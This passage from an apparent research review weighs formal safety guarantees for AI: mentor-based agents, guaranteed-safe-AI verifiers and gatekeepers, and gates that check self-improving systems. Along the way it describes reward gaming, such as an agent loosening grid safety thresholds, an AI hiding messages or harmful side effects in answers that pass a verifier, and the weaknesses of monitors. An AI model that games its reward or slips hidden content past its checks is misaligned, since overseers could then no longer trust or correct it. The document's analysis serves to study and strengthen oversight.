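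Marklund and colleagues expect far more for the grid, suggesting that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. For D to reach a terabyte, a random outcome's chance of being safe would have to be below 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion. Safe outcomes may be that rare if each outcome is a long recording, since nearly all random recordings are noise, but a designer hardly needs to warn the agent about each kind of noise separately.

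The result depends on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the reward of another that differs only in a log entry. In an extended theorem, the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays just as large, because a group is about as hard to attain as each of its members. This is plausible for small groups. But a broad group such as "the lights stay on and the equipment survives" is attainable in nearly every environment, so its p is close to 1 and the bound is small. The theorem therefore does not settle how serious the problem is for values that generalize this broadly.

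The last theorem Marklund and colleagues prove concerns agents with limited capabilities. However few bits the designer supplies, some stated reward and some limit on optimization will make the agent do better than an uninformed policy. The agent has to stay close to that policy, much as a quantilizer stays close to human behavior. But the theorem doesn't specify where to set the limit. They also leave open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by asking the designer questions as it goes along, as agents with mentors do.

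### What an overseer can rely on

The grid's overseer mainly wants to know that the agent will never cause a large blackout. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that powerful AI systems need worst-case guarantees of this kind, because a single failure could do irreversible damage before anyone could correct the system. The system would have to behave acceptably on every input, but it could still perform poorly on many of them.

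The guarantees differ in what the overseer has to supply and in what they leave open.

| Guarantee | What the overseer supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | A reward | All damage on the way |
| A good average under a prior | A prior and a reward | Environments the prior makes improbable |
| Never much worse than a baseline | A known policy and a reward | Harm missing from the reward |
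| Close to a mentor | Someone who knows a safe action | The mentor's own mistakes |
| PAC-safe | A safe starting region and a safety signal | Dangers the signal doesn't measure |

An asymptotically optimal agent can black out the grid while it learns and still meet its guarantee. Comparing the agent to a baseline doesn't help if the reward counts only outages, because the agent can beat the baseline by loosening the thresholds. A PAC-safe agent needs a signal it can't edit that tracks the real danger, such as the temperature of the power lines.

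Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a written definition of a catastrophe, so its guarantee is the most useful of these when the reward is wrong. If its mentor never loosens a threshold, the agent will hardly ever do so either. But a mentor who doesn't understand the thresholds may loosen them, and the agent would learn to copy that.

### What caution costs

An agent that stays close to its mentor can't do much that the mentor couldn't. Marklund and colleagues note that the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but no mentor can demonstrate the cure. Even Kosoy's agent needs an advisor who sometimes takes an optimal action.

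Asking for help also takes time. Suppose an agent takes one step per second, asks about 1% of its steps, and waits five minutes for each answer. A hundred steps then take 400 seconds instead of 100, so a competitor who removes the safeguard works four times as fast. If the agent asks about only 0.01% of its steps, waiting adds 3% to the total time. Questions become rare only over long runs, so the pressure to drop the safeguard is greatest at the start, when the agent has learned the least.

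Customers may not notice the safety they give up by choosing a faster agent. If that agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time its developer can point to a clean record, and a more cautious developer may lose most of its customers.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that formally verified tools would be useful but uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage, but each developer would need a way to check that the others were obeying it.

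### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs that would give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, summarizes the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of anything the AI might do.
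- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** checks whether a proposed output meets the specification according to the world model.

For a power grid, an AI might propose a plan for switching lines on and off, with a proof that no line will overheat. A separate program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be simple even if the AI is too complicated for anyone to understand.

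The proposal doesn't require a proof about the AI's own neural network, and the guarantee can be probabilistic. In one of Ammann's examples, the verifier proves that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Martinez Suñe makes the same point against critics who think the proposal requires a zero failure rate.

Guaranteed safe AI solves a different problem from learning without catastrophe. If a verifier has a correct model of the choice between Heaven and Hell, it can check any policy before the agent acts, and a failed check does no harm, whereas an agent without a model has to guess. The learning problem therefore moves to building the world model. People still have to get the data for that model, and a verifier can't help if the only way to find out whether a line will fail is to overload it.

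Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI are also interested in the learning problem. In *GSAI Seminar December 2025*, Lummis (2025) announced a talk by Plaut on learning with a mentor's help under irreversible dynamics.

### Whether a proof about a model can cover the world

Andrew Dickson's main objection, as Ammann quotes it, is that a proof covers only a "severely simplified" representation of the world. When engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, they proved that bugs in the code wouldn't make it fail, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or whether a transistor might break. Dickson adds that a guarantee about the physical world would require detailed data about its initial state.

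Ammann replies that the model must be sound but need not be complete. A sound model can leave much unspecified, as long as everything it does specify is true. For example, it might only bound a temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value. Like an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, it can allow a set of probability distributions, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe under all of them.

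This answers the demand for precise data, but an engineer can get a sound model by allowing almost anything. If the model permits line temperatures anywhere between 20 and 200 degrees and the limit is 100, the verifier has to reject every plan. If the engineer narrows the range to 20 to 90 degrees to get plans approved, a heat wave may make the model false. The proposal needs models that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build them for non-trivial safety properties.

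Ammann's second line of defense is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds, who considers monitoring an excellent idea, therefore goes too far in objecting that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The monitor's main weakness is that it reacts too late if the first sign of an error is an explosion, and GoSafe's backup controller has the same problem.

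Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if a backup controller is available. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The designer then doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever, but someone must know which states the backup can recover from, which amounts to knowing where the traps are.

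### The specification

A written specification can have the same gaps as a reward. If the grid's specification limited only the number of outages, the verifier would approve the loosened thresholds. Ammann argues that specifying safety is easier than specifying everything people want, since engineers only have to list which states of a particular system are acceptable. They can also publish the list so outsiders can check it for mistakes.

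The debate about dangerous DNA shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect a person. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

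Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original proposal, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and synthesis machines could refuse to make anything else, so that nobody needs to predict harm. This rule is far easier to verify than a prediction of harm. It has the usual drawback of acting only inside a known safe region, because researchers can't make a new sequence until the board has approved it.

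An AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that meets the specification. To prevent this, Ammann would also require a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would communicate at most one bit. But few tasks have only one correct answer, and a commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify.

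Ammann doesn't present the approach as a complete solution. It suits fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It also assumes that the AI can't discover and exploit new physical principles.

Ammann argues that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which makes the safeguard cheaper to maintain. Proofs could also help competitors trust each other, because each can check a proof without seeing the other's secrets. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic signatures with tamper-proof hardware, so people would have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

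### What has happened to the programme

The best-known attempt to carry out the proposal is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that Dalrymple led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The original plan included giving a non-profit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and testing the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

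ARIA (2025) then stopped the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. It expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver many of the same capabilities soon, which made a dedicated team less valuable. ARIA put more effort into the tools for writing models and specifications, and later shifted its applied work mainly toward cybersecurity. Its revised programme thesis also cites the pace of frontier AI as a reason for the change.

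These decisions partly answer Dickson's prediction that AI would help too late, since ARIA now relies on AI for more of the work than it had planned. But they are not evidence that anyone can write a sound and useful model of a power grid. The move toward cybersecurity fits Dickson's view that verification works best on software, where the proof describes the program itself. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old, but a working gatekeeper for a real grid would still be the best reply.

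### Claims that no one can verify safety

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out verification. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable, meaning that people cannot both fully predict the AI and have it meet every safety requirement. One argument relies on incomputability. By Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for *every* program whether it has a given property of behavior, such as never deleting a certain file.

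Undecidability rules out a method that judges every program correctly, but a gatekeeper doesn't need one, because it can reject any program that comes without a valid proof of safety. Programmers have fully verified seL4, the core of an operating system, even though no method could verify all operating systems. Undecidability would matter in practice if someone had to classify arbitrary programs without ever rejecting a safe one.

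*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) proposes, without proof, that a system's certainty multiplied by its scope can never exceed a constant k. Certainty is one minus the system's worst error rate, and scope is the length of the shortest description of its possible inputs and outputs. Floridi sets k below 1, but describing even a pocket calculator's inputs takes more than one bit, so a perfect calculator would break the rule unless it counts as too simple to be covered. The informal idea that verification succeeds by narrowing the task is much more plausible, and it agrees with what Ammann says about chatbots.

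*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe and highly capable AI faces five separate mathematical barriers. One is that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, which means no known method can do it in reasonable time for all large policies. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is always true. It assumes the verifier must handle any possible policy. A designer can avoid this barrier by building only policies that come with proofs of safety, although nobody knows how to do that for today's large neural networks.

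Yao extends the result to policies that are allowed to fail sometimes, but only for tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy could have. If each input consists of 100 yes-or-no values and every combination is equally likely, that rate is about 10⁻³⁰. A tolerance of one in a billion is far looser, and testers could check it with about 3 billion random inputs if they found no failures. Such a test would be expensive but possible, and its result would hold only if real inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Yao's best reply is that a capable system won't encounter inputs at random, because it searches for the exceptions that earn it more reward.

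Yao also claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change to a network's weights can always make it unsafe. That is true at the boundary between safe and unsafe networks, but a network that is safe by some margin stays safe after a small enough change. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%, whereas the expected number would be zero if such policies had measure zero.

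Yao calculates that an AI that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions has a catastrophe every 11.6 days. A fast system whose errors can't be undone therefore needs a much lower error rate, though the calculation doesn't show that safety is impossible. Yao's trilemma is to limit capability, accept risk that nobody can verify, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. Agents that defer to mentors or stay inside a region proven safe are attempts at the third.

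### Gates for systems that improve themselves

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies an AI that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The designer wants the chances of accepting an unsafe change to add up to a finite total, but also wants the gate to keep accepting safe changes forever.

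A gate that classifies changes by their measurable features will eventually stop accepting safe changes if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features and the risk at step n falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. This happens because making the gate stricter about unsafe changes also makes it reject more safe ones. The theorem doesn't cover some slower schedules whose total risk is still finite.

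Scrivens also gives a limit for finite runs. If safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the gate's best measure, and the designer tolerates one expected error over a million steps, a classifier gate can accept at most about 87 safe changes. A verifier that could prove half of all safe changes safe would accept 500,000. The classifier's limit depends heavily on the assumed difference. At five standard deviations, it could accept about 600,000. But Scrivens measured a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations in three systems, which would limit the classifier to fewer than two safe changes.

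This result is more relevant in practice than the claims about undecidability, because developers test new versions of their systems and release those that pass. The result doesn't apply to a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Scrivens's simplest verifier starts from parameters known to be safe and accepts a change if it is too small to use up the safety margin. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this gate accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that estimates of how quickly the model's behavior can change were correct. Without such estimates, the method worked only for updates with at most 17,408 parameters.

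Like SafeMDP, the verifier therefore needs a reliable limit on how fast safety can change. Also, if every accepted change must stay within a fixed distance of the original parameters, the system can keep changing forever without improving much.

### Agreeing on what is safe

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification that people accept. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N people and AI systems must communicate to agree on M objectives. For each objective, every pair must end up with estimates within ε of each other, with high probability. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of

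M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

If we ignore constants, 1,000 participants who want to agree on five objectives to within 1% need to exchange about 33 million bits in total, or 4 kilobytes each, which is easily manageable. For 8 billion people and 100 objectives, the figure is about 660 gigabytes per person. This depends mainly on the assumption that every pair must agree on every objective. Societies usually avoid this by electing representatives or settling on a few shared rules, and Nayebi likewise recommends a small set of values on which people can agree. The theorem also proves only that some difficult cases exist, not that typical disagreements require this much communication.

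In an example from Nayebi, two participants with limited computing power could need more operations than there are atoms in the universe to reach rough agreement on one objective. That number is an upper bound for a particular method, so a better method might need far fewer.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If the beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, the participants need on the order of a billion samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world. The bound applies to overseers who check an agent's behavior at random. They can do better by directly checking the cases where an error would be catastrophic. For example, the grid's operators could review every change to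 a safety threshold, however rare.
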